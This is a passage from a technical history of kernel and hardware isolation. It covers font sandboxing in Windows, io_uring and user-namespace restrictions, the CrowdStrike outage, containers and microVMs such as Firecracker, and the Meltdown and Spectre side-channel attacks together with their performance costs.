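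Attackers already knew about two of these flaws. One had been used to win a prize at a hacking contest in March 2015. The other turned up in July 2015 in files stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software. To trigger it, an attacker only had to set two neighbouring bytes in a font to zero. The kernel then copied 32 bytes past the end of a block of memory, and the exploit used this error to gain full privileges. Microsoft issued an emergency fix on 20 July.

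Windows 10 came out nine days later with a more general remedy. It interpreted fonts in an ordinary process, *fontdrvhost.exe*, inside a sandbox with almost no rights. Nine days was too short a time to design this, so the Hacking Team leak did not cause the change, though the long series of earlier flaws may have. The first version was incomplete. Microsoft's *Type 1 Font Parsing Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020) states that Windows 10 still processed installed fonts in the kernel until version 1703, released in 2017.

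Windows 10 also introduced a cruder protection, a setting that administrators could turn on to stop GDI from loading any font that was not already installed. It made logos and buttons disappear in Internet Explorer on the many sites that draw them with downloaded fonts. The sandbox needed no decision from users and did not spoil web pages. Microsoft (2017) stopped recommending the setting because the sandbox had made the remaining risk acceptable.

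Attacks in 2020 give some idea of what the move achieved. The attackers used flaws in old Adobe font code against Windows 7. Windows 10 had the same flaws, but exploiting them there gave control only of the font sandbox. According to Google Project Zero (2021), this made the font code a much less attractive target, so the attackers used a different flaw on Windows 10. They could still attack Windows 10, but because of the move they had to find and maintain a second exploit.

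The font change altered a default and lasted, but Microsoft's accounts mention no slowdown that users had to accept. Computers in 2015 were far faster than those of 1996, so separation could equally have become fast enough to adopt. The reversal was also partial, since the window manager and most of GDI stayed in the kernel. Microsoft reported attacks in 2016 through a flaw in the window code as well as one in font handling. Windows 8 and later versions let a program give up all access to the graphics system calls that reach the code still in the kernel. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2020-1020* names this option and the font sandbox as the two most important defences against such flaws.

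### Two Linux features that exposed more of the kernel

Linux had always been monolithic, and its developers tried to make it faster by reducing the number of system calls. In 2019 they added io_uring, which lets a program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program puts requests for input and output in one queue, and the kernel puts the results in the other. One system call can submit many requests, and in one mode a kernel thread watches the request queue, so the program rarely needs to make a call. Soares and Stumm had proposed a similar scheme in 2010.

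Linux's io_uring interface saved crossings between programs and the kernel but gave every program access to a large body of new, complicated kernel code. Google was paying outside researchers for working exploits against Linux, and in June 2023 it reported that 60% of the submissions had used io_uring. It had paid about $1 million for those submissions, out of $1.8 million in total. Google turned io_uring off in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it.

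Software on those systems had to fall back on older and often slower calls. This was a clear case of Google taking back isolation, because it changed the default and knowingly gave up speed. It acted on the evidence of exploits it had bought, without waiting for a known disaster. The Linux project left io_uring on by default, though version 6.6, released in October 2023, gave administrators a switch to disable it.

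Since 2013 Linux has allowed any user to create a user namespace, for convenience rather than speed. A user namespace gives a process its own set of user identities, so that it can be the administrator inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. People can then run containers without an administrator's help, and browsers can build sandboxes for web pages. But a process that is the administrator inside its namespace can also reach kernel code, such as the code that handles rules for filtering network traffic, that was previously open only to real administrators.

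Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, restricted user namespaces, citing Google's finding that 44% of the exploits in its reward programme needed them. Ubuntu 23.10 introduced the restriction in 2023, and Ubuntu 24.04 turned it on by default in April 2024. A program could then use user namespaces fully only if the system had a security profile that allowed it. Canonical supplied profiles for many well-known programs, but others stopped working, including desktop applications that users had downloaded as single files and that relied on a built-in browser sandbox. Some users started these applications with the sandbox disabled, so the kernel stayed protected but the applications lost the sandbox's protection.

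In March 2025 the security company Qualys published three ways around the restriction, each using programs or profiles already on a standard Ubuntu system. These gave an attacker access to the code that Canonical had meant to block, but did not by themselves give control of the kernel.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Running in the Windows kernel lets security products start before other software, see what every program does and resist attempts to switch them off. They can also inspect busy network or file traffic with fewer switches between user mode and kernel mode. But this puts another company's code in the kernel, on which the whole machine depends.

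On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its security product for businesses. The update contained new detection rules, not a new driver. One rule referred to a 21st item of input, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon's driver tried to read the missing item, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The driver loaded early at each startup, so many machines crashed again before they could receive a fix.

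CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Someone had to start many of the computers in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. No attacker was involved. The same mistake in an ordinary process would probably have stopped Falcon and left Windows running. The 1996 white paper had dismissed this difference for graphics because a computer with no display was useless anyway, but a hospital computer that temporarily loses its security software can still show patient records.

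Microsoft did not simply remove such products from the kernel. A spokesman cited a 2009 agreement with the European Commission that required Microsoft to give outside security companies the same access to Windows as its own products had. The companies also needed a replacement for kernel access that was fast enough and hard for an attacker to disable. Apple had offered one for the Mac since 2019 and then gradually closed its kernel to outside code.

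In September 2024 Microsoft met with security companies to discuss the problem, and in June 2025 it announced a private preview of a Windows platform that would let their products run outside the kernel. It also required its security partners to test updates more thoroughly and release them in stages. The preview did not ban kernel drivers, so it did not yet change the default for customers. The update rules took effect sooner, but they make a faulty update less likely without limiting the damage it can do once it reaches the kernel.

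## Containers and the return of the separate kernel, 2000 to 2020

Web hosting companies needed more from a shared kernel than personal computer owners did. By 2001, hosting companies were renting space on a single machine to many unrelated customers, most of whom expected administrator rights.

Virtual machines were one solution, and they were returning at about this time. x86 processors did not block some sensitive instructions, so VMware, which sold its first product in 1999, translated the guest's code as it ran. The Xen hypervisor (2003) instead required a modified guest operating system that called the hypervisor directly. Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtual machines in the mid-2000s, and in 2007 Linux gained KVM, which uses that support to make Linux itself a hypervisor. But every virtual machine still needed its own kernel and a fixed share of memory. Hosting companies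 could avoid most of this overhead by running one kernel that looked like a separate kernel to each customer.

### From jails to Docker

A process confined with chroot could still see every other process on the machine. If it had administrator rights, it could escape by calling chroot a second time. In 2000 FreeBSD added jails, which separated processes and network resources as well as files. According to Randal, a customer could have administrator rights inside a jail while the kernel blocked any operation that would affect the rest of the machine.

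Linux-VServer, a set of changes to the Linux kernel, offered something similar from 2001. *Container-based Operating System Virtualization*, a 2007 paper by Soltesz, VServer's maintainer Pötzl and colleagues, described its design. The kernel kept one list of processes for the whole machine and hid other containers' entries from each container. It limited each container to certain network addresses, but all containers used the same routing tables because the developers wanted full network speed. Containers also shared identical files until one tried to change a file, and the kernel then gave that container a private copy. A typical Linux server installation took about 500 MB of disk space, but ten sharing files this way took about 700 MB in total.

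Sun's Solaris system gained a similar feature called Zones. Randal dates it to 2004, while *Containers* (Bottomley and Emelyanov, 2014) dates it to 2001. The official Linux kernel gained these abilities gradually. Namespaces, which hide resources, arrived between 2002 and 2013, and control groups, which limit resource use, came from work that began in 2006. In 2008 a tool called LXC combined these features, and Docker, launched in 2013, built on LXC.

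| System | What each container had to itself | What containers still shared |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD jails | View of files, processes and network; an administrator with powers only inside the jail | Kernel |
| Linux-VServer | View of files and processes; network addresses; limits on memory and processor time | Kernel, process numbering, routing tables, cached disk data, identical files |
| Solaris Zones | View of files and processes; a limit on processor time | Kernel |
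| Docker | View of files, process numbers and network; resource limits | Kernel, stored files, usually the numbering of users |

Sharing user numbers between container and host was a serious weakness. Unix identifies the administrator as user 0, and if user 0 in a container is also user 0 on the host, anyone who breaks out of the container controls the machine. User namespaces remove this weakness, but Bottomley and Emelyanov wrote that they did not really work in the official kernel until 2012 and that Linux distributions were only starting to turn them on in 2014. Both men worked for Parallels, which sold a rival container system, but Randal also reports that work to support user namespaces in Docker was still under way years later.

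### Density, start-up time and speed

Soltesz and colleagues had experience with more than 700 VServer machines on PlanetLab, a network of computers that research organisations contributed for experiments. An average machine had 1 GB of memory and often had 60 containers with running processes, although only 10 to 15 did noticeable work in any five minutes. A machine held at most 90 containers, and dividing the memory equally among that many would have left each with about 10 MB. PlanetLab instead let containers compete for memory. When the machine was about to run out, a monitoring program reset the container that was using the most.

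Tests in 2007 compared VServer with Xen on a server with two 3.2 GHz processors and 4 GB of memory. VServer performed about as well as ordinary Linux. Starting a program through the command shell took 1.05 milliseconds under VServer and 1.82 under Xen. Network throughput under Xen was 38% lower than under ordinary Linux when host and guest shared a processor, and 21% lower when each had its own. Xen's device drivers ran in a separate, privileged virtual machine, so every packet had to pass through two operating systems. Xen was also 19 to 25% slower in a test that imitated a file server, and 5 to 17% slower at compiling the Linux kernel from files in memory. When eight copies of a database ran at once, Xen performed 45% worse than VServer.

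Xen did better in two tests. It beat ordinary Linux on a workload resembling a mail server because it combined many small writes into fewer large ones. It also protected a database from another workload that kept writing a 6 GB file. Under VServer, that workload's data filled the kernel's shared disk cache and forced the database to read from disk again, though disabling the swap file mostly fixed this. Soltesz and colleagues argued that in some situations it was acceptable "to trade isolation for efficiency".

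By 2016, hardware support had removed much of the speed difference between virtual machines and containers. In *Containers and Virtual Machines at Scale*, Sharma, Chaufournier and colleagues compared KVM virtual machines with LXC containers on a four-core server. KVM was less than 3% slower on programs that mainly used the processor and about 10% slower on an in-memory database. There was no noticeable difference on a web auction site used to test the network. KVM did about 80% worse on small random disk reads and writes, which the researchers had chosen as the worst case for KVM.

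Companies that sold cheap hosting cared more about how many virtual servers fit on a machine than about these differences. In 2014 the cheapest virtual servers cost about $10 a month, and Bottomley and Emelyanov estimated that more than half of the "virtual servers" on the market were really containers. A machine could hold about three times as many containers as virtual machines, which often decided whether the hosting company made a profit. At $10 each, a hypothetical machine with room for 50 virtual machines would bring in $500 a month, while 150 containers on it would bring in $1,500. A 10% difference in speed could not make up for that. Most of the extra room came from sharing one kernel's file cache, which was also how a neighbour could slow down the database.

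Large companies cared less about density, since they could afford more machines. Containers appealed to them partly for their fast starts and easier packaging. Ordinary virtual machines took tens of seconds to boot, while a container started in less than a second, so a company could add copies of a program as demand rose without keeping many spare machines running. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Docker image containing the database MySQL took up 0.37 GB, compared with 1.68 GB for a virtual machine. The Docker image took 129 seconds to build instead of 236, and starting another container from it needed only 112 KB more disk space. For these companies, replacing one virtual machine per application with containers relaxed isolation, because applications that had run on separate kernels now shared one.

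### Shared kernels for colleagues, virtual machines for strangers

Large cloud companies ran their own work on shared kernels but were more cautious with customers. In 2007 Google hired the developers of control groups and began moving all of its operations into containers. When it later offered a container service to customers, it ran their containers inside virtual machines, as did Amazon's container service. An attacker who escaped from a container would land in a virtual machine that held only one customer's work.

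Sharma and colleagues wrote that sharing a Linux kernel between customers was widely considered too risky. Docker's early record supports that view. Randal cites a study of flaws in Docker and its container library from 2014 and 2015. Most of the flaws concerned file isolation and could give an attacker greater privileges when Docker ran as administrator.

Containers also gave less protection than virtual machines from neighbours that used too many resources. Sharma and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel next to a program that endlessly created new processes. The compilation did not finish in any reasonable time in a container, but it finished in a virtual machine with a 30% loss of performance. A neighbour that kept requesting memory cut the throughput of a business application by 32% in a container and 11% in a virtual machine. A neighbour that used the disk heavily increased delays eightfold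 in containers but only twofold in virtual machines, although disk access in the virtual machines was already slow, so there was less performance to lose. An overloaded network affected both about equally.

Since all the containers in a virtual machine belonged to the same customer, the operator could let them use each other's idle memory and processor time. One test program ran about 2% faster this way than in separate virtual machines, and another ran about 5% faster.

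Some companies did let strangers share a kernel. Cheap hosting companies had done so since about 2001, using kernels modified to withstand a hostile administrator inside a container. The cloud company Joyent used containers on Solaris, whose isolation Sharma and colleagues considered strong enough for this.

### Putting a kernel back

In 2017 and 2018, three projects (Kata Containers, Google's gVisor and Amazon's Firecracker) offered a separate kernel for each container or small job while trying to keep the convenience of containers.

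Kata Containers puts a virtual machine around each container or group of related containers. When a user starts a container through Docker as usual, Kata's software on the host starts a hypervisor, originally QEMU, with a Linux kernel stripped of nearly all optional features. A very small operating system boots inside the virtual machine and starts a program called the agent. The agent creates an ordinary container from files that the host shares with the virtual machine, then runs the user's program in it. Kata passes the user's later commands to the agent. To reach the host, an attacker has to escape the container and then the virtual machine.

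gVisor doesn't need a complete virtual machine. Its user-space kernel, called the Sentry, cannot open files on the host itself, so it asks a second process, the Gofer, to do it. This extra step limits what an attacker can do after taking over the Sentry, but it also slows down work with files.

van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, measured how much these designs slowed programs down. A Docker container took about 100 milliseconds to start and stop, gVisor about 190 and Kata about 600. Starting a container through Docker's background service, as most users do, added another 250 milliseconds or so. With large disk reads and writes, gVisor and Kata reached at best half the speed of most other systems. Much of the loss came from 9P, an old protocol for sharing files over a network. When van Rijn and Rellermeyer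 gave Kata a newer method designed for virtual machines, its disk speed matched QEMU's.

Docker's network throughput was about 10% lower than the bare machine's, and Kata's was about 25% lower, similar to QEMU's. gVisor was far slower than either because its developers had written their own network software, which still lacked many features that improve speed. Its slower network responses took three to four times as long as those of the other systems. But programs that mainly used the processor ran at about normal speed on both gVisor and Kata.

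### How Firecracker made virtual machines small

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code, called functions, in response to events such as web requests. Lambda, launched in 2014, originally ran each function in a container but put different customers in different virtual machines. Amazon was dissatisfied because fixed-size virtual machines were hard to fill efficiently. It also had to choose how many system calls to block inside the containers, since blocking more made them safer but broke some customers' programs.

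Firecracker kept KVM but replaced QEMU, the program that imitates the rest of the computer. QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and supported over 40 devices, including floppy drives and sound cards. Amazon's engineers started with crosvm, a smaller program from Google's ChromeOS, and removed most of what Lambda didn't need. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and supported a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The engineers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Each virtual machine had its own Firecracker process, which ran in a further sandbox that allowed only 24 system calls and 30 types of device command.

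Removing devices was a sensible way to reduce risk. In 2015, for example, researchers found a security flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller, which hardly any cloud customer needed. Amazon also gave each virtual machine a simple disk instead of access to the host's file system, because file systems contain a lot of complex kernel code.

*Firecracker* reports that a microVM started running the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds and that one server could create up to 150 microVMs per second. The guest kernel affected startup time as much as the hypervisor. In the same tests, the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start than the stripped-down one, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker did not emulate.

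Even 125 milliseconds was too long for some requests, so Lambda kept a few microVMs running in advance. The number it needed follows from a simple rule:

spare microVMs = new microVMs needed per second × seconds to create one

When Lambda creates 8 microVMs per second and each takes 0.125 seconds to start, it needs one spare on average. If each took 2 seconds, it would need 16. Faster starts also save memory because fewer spares are needed, and memory made up about 40% of the price of a typical server. The smallest Lambda functions used 128 MB. QEMU's 131 MB overhead would have more than doubled their memory use, while Firecracker's 3 MB added about 2%.

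Lambda also relied on customers not all being busy at once. Amazon promised functions up to ten times as much memory and processor capacity as its servers had, and more than twenty times as much in tests. This is safest when a server holds many unrelated functions, because their busy periods rarely coincide. MicroVMs were small enough for one server to hold many functions without putting different customers on the same kernel.

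Disk and network access were slower. The test server could make more than 340,000 small disk reads per second, but a Firecracker guest managed only about 13,000 because Firecracker handled requests one at a time. Firecracker also did not guarantee that written data had reached the disk, which made its write speed look better than it was. A single network connection ran at about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host and 20 to 24 under QEMU. Amazon considered this adequate for Lambda. A large database would come close to these limits, but a web request or a short calculation rarely would.

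van Rijn and Rellermeyer disputed Amazon's claim about start-up time. They measured the whole life of a microVM, from creating its process to shutting it down, and got about 350 milliseconds for Firecracker, slower than both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, a related program from Intel. They objected that Amazon's fastest results left out the time needed to configure Firecracker before booting. But when they replaced Linux with OSv, a very small operating system, Firecracker was the fastest of the hypervisors they tried. These results make it hard to say which hypervisor starts fastest in general, though any of them was much faster than the tens of seconds that virtual machines had commonly needed.

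### Are ordinary containers better isolated?

van Rijn and Rellermeyer also tried to measure isolation, with a surprising result. OSv, the best-isolated system by their measure, is a unikernel, an application built together with its own minimal kernel. Ordinary containers came close behind it. Firecracker, gVisor and Kata, which their developers had designed for stronger isolation, all did worse.

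Their method extended the "horizontal attack profile", an idea of James Bottomley, who had also co-written the 2014 article on containers. Bottomley reasoned that a system is more exposed if it uses more of the host kernel's code, because each piece of code may contain a flaw. van Rijn and Rellermeyer ran tests of the processor, memory, disk and network on each system, and also started it and left it idle for a minute. Meanwhile they recorded which functions of the host kernel it used. (A function here is a small named section of the kernel's code.) They then gave each function a weight:

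isolation score = sum of the estimated chances of attack for all host kernel functions used

A lower score means better isolation. A statistical model estimated how likely someone was to exploit a known flaw within a year. According to *A Study of Performance and Security Across the Virtualization Spectrum* (van Rijn, 2021), the researchers linked past Linux flaws to the functions that developers had changed to fix them. A function with no recorded flaw counted as zero.

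The score is useful for measuring how much host code a system relies on in normal operation. For example, it showed that moving a kernel into an ordinary process, as in gVisor, does not necessarily reduce the variety of host code used. A developer could use this information to look for calls to remove.

Counting the kernel functions that ordinary programs use is much less useful for predicting whether an attacker can escape. The test programs behaved normally, but an attacker would look for rarely used system calls, and code in a container can make any call that its filter allows. Under Firecracker, the hypervisor process makes most of the calls to the host, and an attacker would have to take over that process before choosing them freely. *Firecracker* cites research that found only 3% of kernel flaws in frequently used code, which Amazon's engineers say their hypervisor mostly uses. The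 count may therefore miss most of the dangerous functions.

van Rijn and Rellermeyer acknowledged some of these limits. The score gives no credit for a second barrier, such as Kata's virtual machine around a container, and does not cover attacks between neighbours. van Rijn adds that containers may have looked safer because they were newer and researchers had found fewer of their flaws. The good score of Cloud Hypervisor may simply have reflected missing features. For these reasons, the ranking is weak evidence that containers are safer than microVMs. van Rijn also found no clear relationship between a system's score and its speed, but the same weaknesses make it hard to conclude that stronger isolation costs nothing.

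### What the new designs were responding to

In February 2019 the developers of runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to create containers, announced a serious flaw. A hostile container could overwrite runc on the host and so gain control of the machine. The developers fixed the flaw by making runc run from a protected copy of itself. The flaw shows why people might want a stronger boundary than a container, but it did not lead to Kata, gVisor and Firecracker, which had all been released by the end of 2018.

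Kata, gVisor and Firecracker all came before the runc announcement, so it cannot have prompted them. Kata appeared in 2017 and grew out of Intel's earlier Clear Containers, and gVisor followed in 2018. AIwire's *AWS Firecracker Takes on Serverless Security, Speed Challenges* (2018) reported the launch of Firecracker on 30 November that year, more than two months before the runc announcement, and Amazon was already using Firecracker in Lambda.

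Earlier flaws may have influenced the project somewhat. Besides the problems with Docker's file isolation, *Firecracker* mentions two flaws from 2017 and 2018 as examples of how hard it is to stop the kernel's status files from leaking information. But kernel flaws turned up regularly, and Amazon does not present either of these as the reason for the project.

*How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (Amazon Science, 2020) says customers wanted Lambda to respond faster and adjust more quickly to demand, which Amazon could not provide with traditional virtual machines. Amazon has an obvious reason to present its product as a response to customers, but the account fits Lambda's history. Amazon had never relied on containers to separate customers, so Firecracker was not restoring a lost boundary. It reduced the overhead of the existing one and also gave each function its own kernel, even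 when two functions belonged to the same customer.

The falling overhead of virtualization therefore explains the return of the separate kernel better than a single incident does. Hardware support and KVM were already available, and engineers had found that much of the delay in starting a virtual machine came from unnecessary devices and kernel features. In 2016, Sharma and colleagues measured an early lightweight virtual machine from Intel that started in less than 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a Docker container. Not everyone switched, however. Demand was strongest among services that ran strangers' code in very small pieces, where both the danger of a shared kernel and the overhead of an ordinary virtual machine were greatest.

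None of this clearly shows a return to stricter isolation at the expense of speed. Lambda's new default was stricter and it lasted, but customers also got faster scaling and Amazon could use its servers more efficiently. Disk and network access was slower, though the loss was small for most functions. Kata and gVisor were optional, and operators had to choose them. In 2021 Docker still used runc by default, with all the containers on a machine sharing one kernel.

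One part of the move to Firecracker did trade speed for security. A separate kernel could not prevent the speculative-execution leaks that researchers had announced in January 2018. Amazon therefore turned off simultaneous multithreading, a feature that lets one processor core run two programs at once, on its Firecracker servers. Its older Lambda servers had kept the feature on and protected customers by assigning each virtual machine to particular cores.

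## Speculative execution and the emergency repairs, 1995 to 2019

The leaks that made Amazon turn off multithreading came from features that keep a processor busy while it waits for memory. A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, and without these features a processor would be idle much of the time.

Caches avoid many of these waits. Each core of a modern Intel processor typically has two small caches of its own and shares a larger one with the other cores (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, *Spectre Attacks*, 2018). If the data an instruction needs is in none of these caches, the processor can run later instructions that don't depend on that data. This technique is called out-of-order execution.

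Branches make this harder. A branch is a point where the next instruction depends on a condition, such as whether a number is within a permitted range. If the number hasn't arrived from memory, the processor can't yet determine which path the program will take, so it predicts the outcome from recent branches, saves a checkpoint of its registers and continues along the predicted path. This is speculative execution, which Intel brought to its x86 processors with the Pentium Pro in 1995. The processor keeps the results if the prediction was right, and otherwise discards them and returns to the checkpoint.

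If a branch has to wait 200 cycles for a value, the processor can guess the branch's outcome and keep working. A wrong guess wastes about as much time as waiting would have, so if 95% of guesses are correct, the average loss falls from 200 cycles to about 10.

Simultaneous multithreading uses some of the remaining idle time by running a second program's instructions on the same core. Intel introduced it in the Pentium 4 as Hyper-Threading. The two programs share most of the core, including its caches.

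Processor designers promised that none of this would change a program's results, but they promised nothing about its timing. Heiser and Yarom argue in *Insecure by design* that this was the underlying mistake. The specification shared by hardware and software engineers leaves out how long operations take, so engineers cannot use it to determine whether a system leaks secrets through timing.

### The warnings of 2005 and 2009

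In 2005 Colin Percival, a member of FreeBSD's security team, showed that one program on a Pentium 4 could steal a cryptographic key from another running on the same core. The spying program in Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* filled the core's smallest cache with its own data, then repeatedly timed itself reading the data back. Slow reads showed which parts of the cache the other program had just used.

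Percival's attack targeted OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it performed an operation with a private RSA key. The order of squarings and multiplications in the calculation depended on the key, and the two left different patterns in the cache. Percival recovered an average of about 310 bits of each 512-bit secret number from these patterns, enough to work out the rest easily. Two cooperating programs could also use the cache to pass data at 400 kilobytes per second, a much faster version of the covert channels that Lampson had described in 1973.

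Percival recommended that operating systems never run two threads with different privileges on one core at the same time. The simplest way to ensure this was to leave the second thread of every core unused. Cryptographers could also rewrite their code so that its memory accesses did not depend on the key, a change that might slow RSA by as little as 10%.

Linux developers were mostly unconvinced. In the mailing-list discussion *Hyper-Threading Vulnerability* (Micsko, 2005), Andi Kleen argued that the encryption code was at fault and that giving up a speed-up of as much as 15% made no sense. Another developer pointed out that on a busy machine the attacker would struggle to get onto the same core as the victim. Torvalds (2005), who created Linux, doubted that anyone would manage a real attack and wrote that "nobody cares" about the covert channel.

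A published demonstration was enough to make FreeBSD restore a little isolation by changing its default. In an exchange about *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-05:09.htt* (2005), Percival explained that the update stopped programs from using the second thread of each core unless the administrator allowed it. Ubuntu also shipped a patch that turned Hyper-Threading off by default. Percival's *cvs commit* (2007) turned Hyper-Threading off again in the branch for FreeBSD 7, though not in the development version.

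Poul-Henning Kamp, another FreeBSD developer, thought a wider change would face a political obstacle, because Intel would be left with "a pretty dud feature" if every operating system let only threads of the same program share a core. Smørgrav (2005) replied that Intel itself recommended this arrangement, because unrelated programs tend to push each other's data out of the cache.

Cloud computing then gave attackers an easier way to run code beside a stranger's. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tried to place their virtual machines on the same physical servers as chosen targets in EC2, Amazon's cloud service. They launched hundreds of machines and found that Amazon's internal network addresses revealed each machine's location and type. They then used this to start many machines of the same type and in the same area as a target. In some realistic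 cases, this gave them a 40% chance of sharing the target's server for a few dollars.

Once there, they timed reads of their own cached data before and after other virtual machines had run. Slower reads meant that a neighbour had been active. On EC2 they could distinguish levels of traffic to a website on a neighbouring virtual machine that they also controlled. On a similar server in their laboratory, they detected keystrokes in another virtual machine, missing 5% and timing the rest to within about 13 milliseconds. Earlier research had used keystroke timings to help recover passwords.

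The researchers did not steal any keys from a neighbour, partly because Amazon's processors did not use Hyper-Threading. But they concluded that the only certain protection was to avoid sharing a machine, and proposed letting customers pay for their own servers. If the provider placed virtual machines well, this should waste no more than the price of one machine per customer, which would be a much larger share of a small customer's spending than of a large one's.

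AWS's reply, *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (2009), announced safeguards against mapping the network but called the side-channel attacks hypothetical. It said the researchers had tested them in a laboratory with different configurations from EC2's. They had tested the keystroke attack that way, but they had measured web traffic on EC2 itself. In 2011, Amazon began offering dedicated machines at a higher price.

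These warnings changed few defaults because the known attacks worked only under favourable conditions or revealed little, while multithreading and shared servers brought benefits every day. People also disagreed about who should fix the problem. Encryption libraries could protect their own keys, so processor makers and most operating system developers had a reason to leave their products alone.

*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) presented a general defence against timing attacks, an experimental hypervisor called Deterland. It replaced each virtual machine's clock with a count of the machine's own instructions and held back network and disk traffic until the end of fixed intervals. Some calculations lost less than 10% of their speed, but interactive programs lost more.

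People were readier to accept separation where it slowed their systems little. In an older post on the blog that carries *Insecure by design*, Heiser reported that hypervisor vendors recommended turning off Hyper-Threading, which probably did little to speed up typical cloud services anyway. Turning it off still left the larger cache that cores share open to attack, and Heiser's group had used that cache to steal encryption keys from another virtual machine. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) reported that another team had built a fast covert channel between virtual machines on Amazon's servers.

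### How discarded work leaves a trace

The attacks of 2005 and 2009 revealed only which memory a victim had used. Meltdown and Spectre, which became public on 3 January 2018, could reveal the memory's contents.

When a processor discards speculative work, it restores its registers but not its caches. Any data that the discarded instructions fetched from memory stays in the cache. If a secret value determined which location they read, that location is then faster to read than the others, and a program that measures the difference can work out the secret.

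Meltdown used this effect to read the kernel's memory. Operating systems once included that memory in every process's page tables, marked as forbidden, so that the processor did not have to change tables at each system call. On affected Intel processors, when an ordinary program tried to read a forbidden address, the instructions that followed could briefly work with the value before the processor blocked the read. The program never received the value directly, but it could recover it from the cache.

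The kernel's part of the tables usually covered all or most of the machine's physical memory, including data that belonged to other programs. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read this memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with errors in 0.02% of bytes. At that rate, copying 16 gigabytes would take about nine hours. They recovered saved passwords from the Firefox browser, and the attack also worked in virtual machines they rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean.

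Containers gave no protection against Meltdown, because they shared a kernel whose page tables mapped the whole host's memory. Lipp and colleagues read one container's data from inside another, and warned that cheap hosting companies were especially exposed. A fully virtualised machine had its own page tables and, as the previous section described, its own kernel, so Meltdown mainly exposed that machine's own memory, even though the flaw was in the hardware.

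Spectre made a victim program leak data that the program itself was allowed to read, without breaking the ban on reading kernel memory. For example, a program may check that a requested position is inside a list before reading from it. If earlier requests have all passed the check, the processor may predict that the next one will pass too and read beyond the end of the list before the check is complete. An attacker who influences both the prediction and the request can make the processor read secret data this way, even though it later discards the work.

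A second form of Spectre used branches whose destination varies. The processor's record of past destinations identified branches by only part of their address, so one program's branches could influence predictions for another program's. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a Spectre attack in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, that read memory from the browser running it.

| | Meltdown | Spectre |
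|---|---|---|
| What it could read | Kernel memory, often including other programs' data | Memory that the victim program could read |
| What the attacker needed from the victim | Nothing beyond having data in memory | Suitable instructions in the victim's own code |
| Processors on which the researchers showed it | Intel | Intel, AMD and ARM designs |
| Main repair in 2018 | Separate page tables for the kernel | Many changes to compilers, firmware, kernels and browsers |

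Lipp and colleagues could not make Meltdown work on AMD or ARM processors, but warned that a better attack might succeed. Intel said in a statement quoted in *Insecure by design* that the affected devices were "operating as designed". This was true in a narrow sense, since both attacks left the programs' official results correct.

### Separate page tables and their cost

Turning off out-of-order execution would have stopped Meltdown, but Lipp and colleagues considered the loss of speed "devastating". A better repair already existed in KAISER, which researchers had proposed in 2017 to keep attackers from locating the kernel in memory. It gave each process two sets of page tables. The set in use while the program ran left out nearly all of the kernel, so Meltdown had no address from which to read it.

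Linux adopted the idea as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Windows and macOS added their own versions. When a program makes a system call, a small piece of kernel code that appears in both sets of tables switches the processor to the full set. The kernel switches back before the program continues, so each call adds two changes of tables. Interrupts from devices and timers need the same changes.

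Gregg's synthetic test measured the slowdown at different rates of system calls. The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018) gives Gregg's estimate as about 2% at 50,000 calls per second on each processor. That is an extra 400 nanoseconds per call. With the same delay per call, 10,000 calls per second would slow a processor by 0.4%, consistent with Gregg's expectation that the many Netflix services below that rate would slow by less than 0.5%.

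Programs that kept a lot of data in use could lose much more time per call. In the most extreme setting of Gregg's test, the overhead exceeded 800%, and the processor spent about half its cycles looking up addresses. Ordinary services don't behave like this, and Gregg expected an overhead of between 0.1% and 6% on Netflix's cloud systems, falling to less than 2% after tuning.

Part of the tuning was to use larger memory pages, which need fewer address translations. In the test where preserving translations had already cut the loss to about 0.5%, larger pages turned it into a 3% gain. However, the gain came from the larger pages, which the servers could have used without KPTI.

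How much KPTI slowed a program could depend more on the program's design than on its purpose. *MyISAM and KPTI*, from MariaDB, reports that KPTI made searches through whole tables much slower with MyISAM, an old storage method that relies on the kernel to read rows. Aria, another storage method, kept rows in the database's own memory, and its largest search took 6.34 seconds without KPTI and 6.30 with it. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) reports an average slowdown of 22% in tests of single kernel operations.

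The average effect across many companies' machines was modest. *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga*, from the performance software company Datadog, reports that time spent in the kernel rose on 3 January 2018 on the servers Datadog monitored, but by less than 1% of total processor time. The increase disappeared after nine days, presumably because of improved updates. Such an average includes many idle servers and can hide large losses on a few busy ones.

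### Spectre repairs and the emergency updates

KPTI did nothing against Spectre, because the victim was reading its own memory. Developers could block speculation by adding a special instruction after a check, but a compiler that added one at every branch would have made programs far too slow. Developers had to find the dangerous checks and change them individually.

Google's engineers devised retpoline to protect branches with variable destinations. This compiler technique replaces each such branch with instructions whose predicted destination an attacker cannot choose. Intel's alternative was a firmware update that let the kernel restrict the processor's predictions. T-Systems, which runs a cloud service, measured both repairs with a test that only made system calls, and described the effect of the firmware method as "dramatic". Retpoline became the preferred method in Linux on most processors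 of the time.

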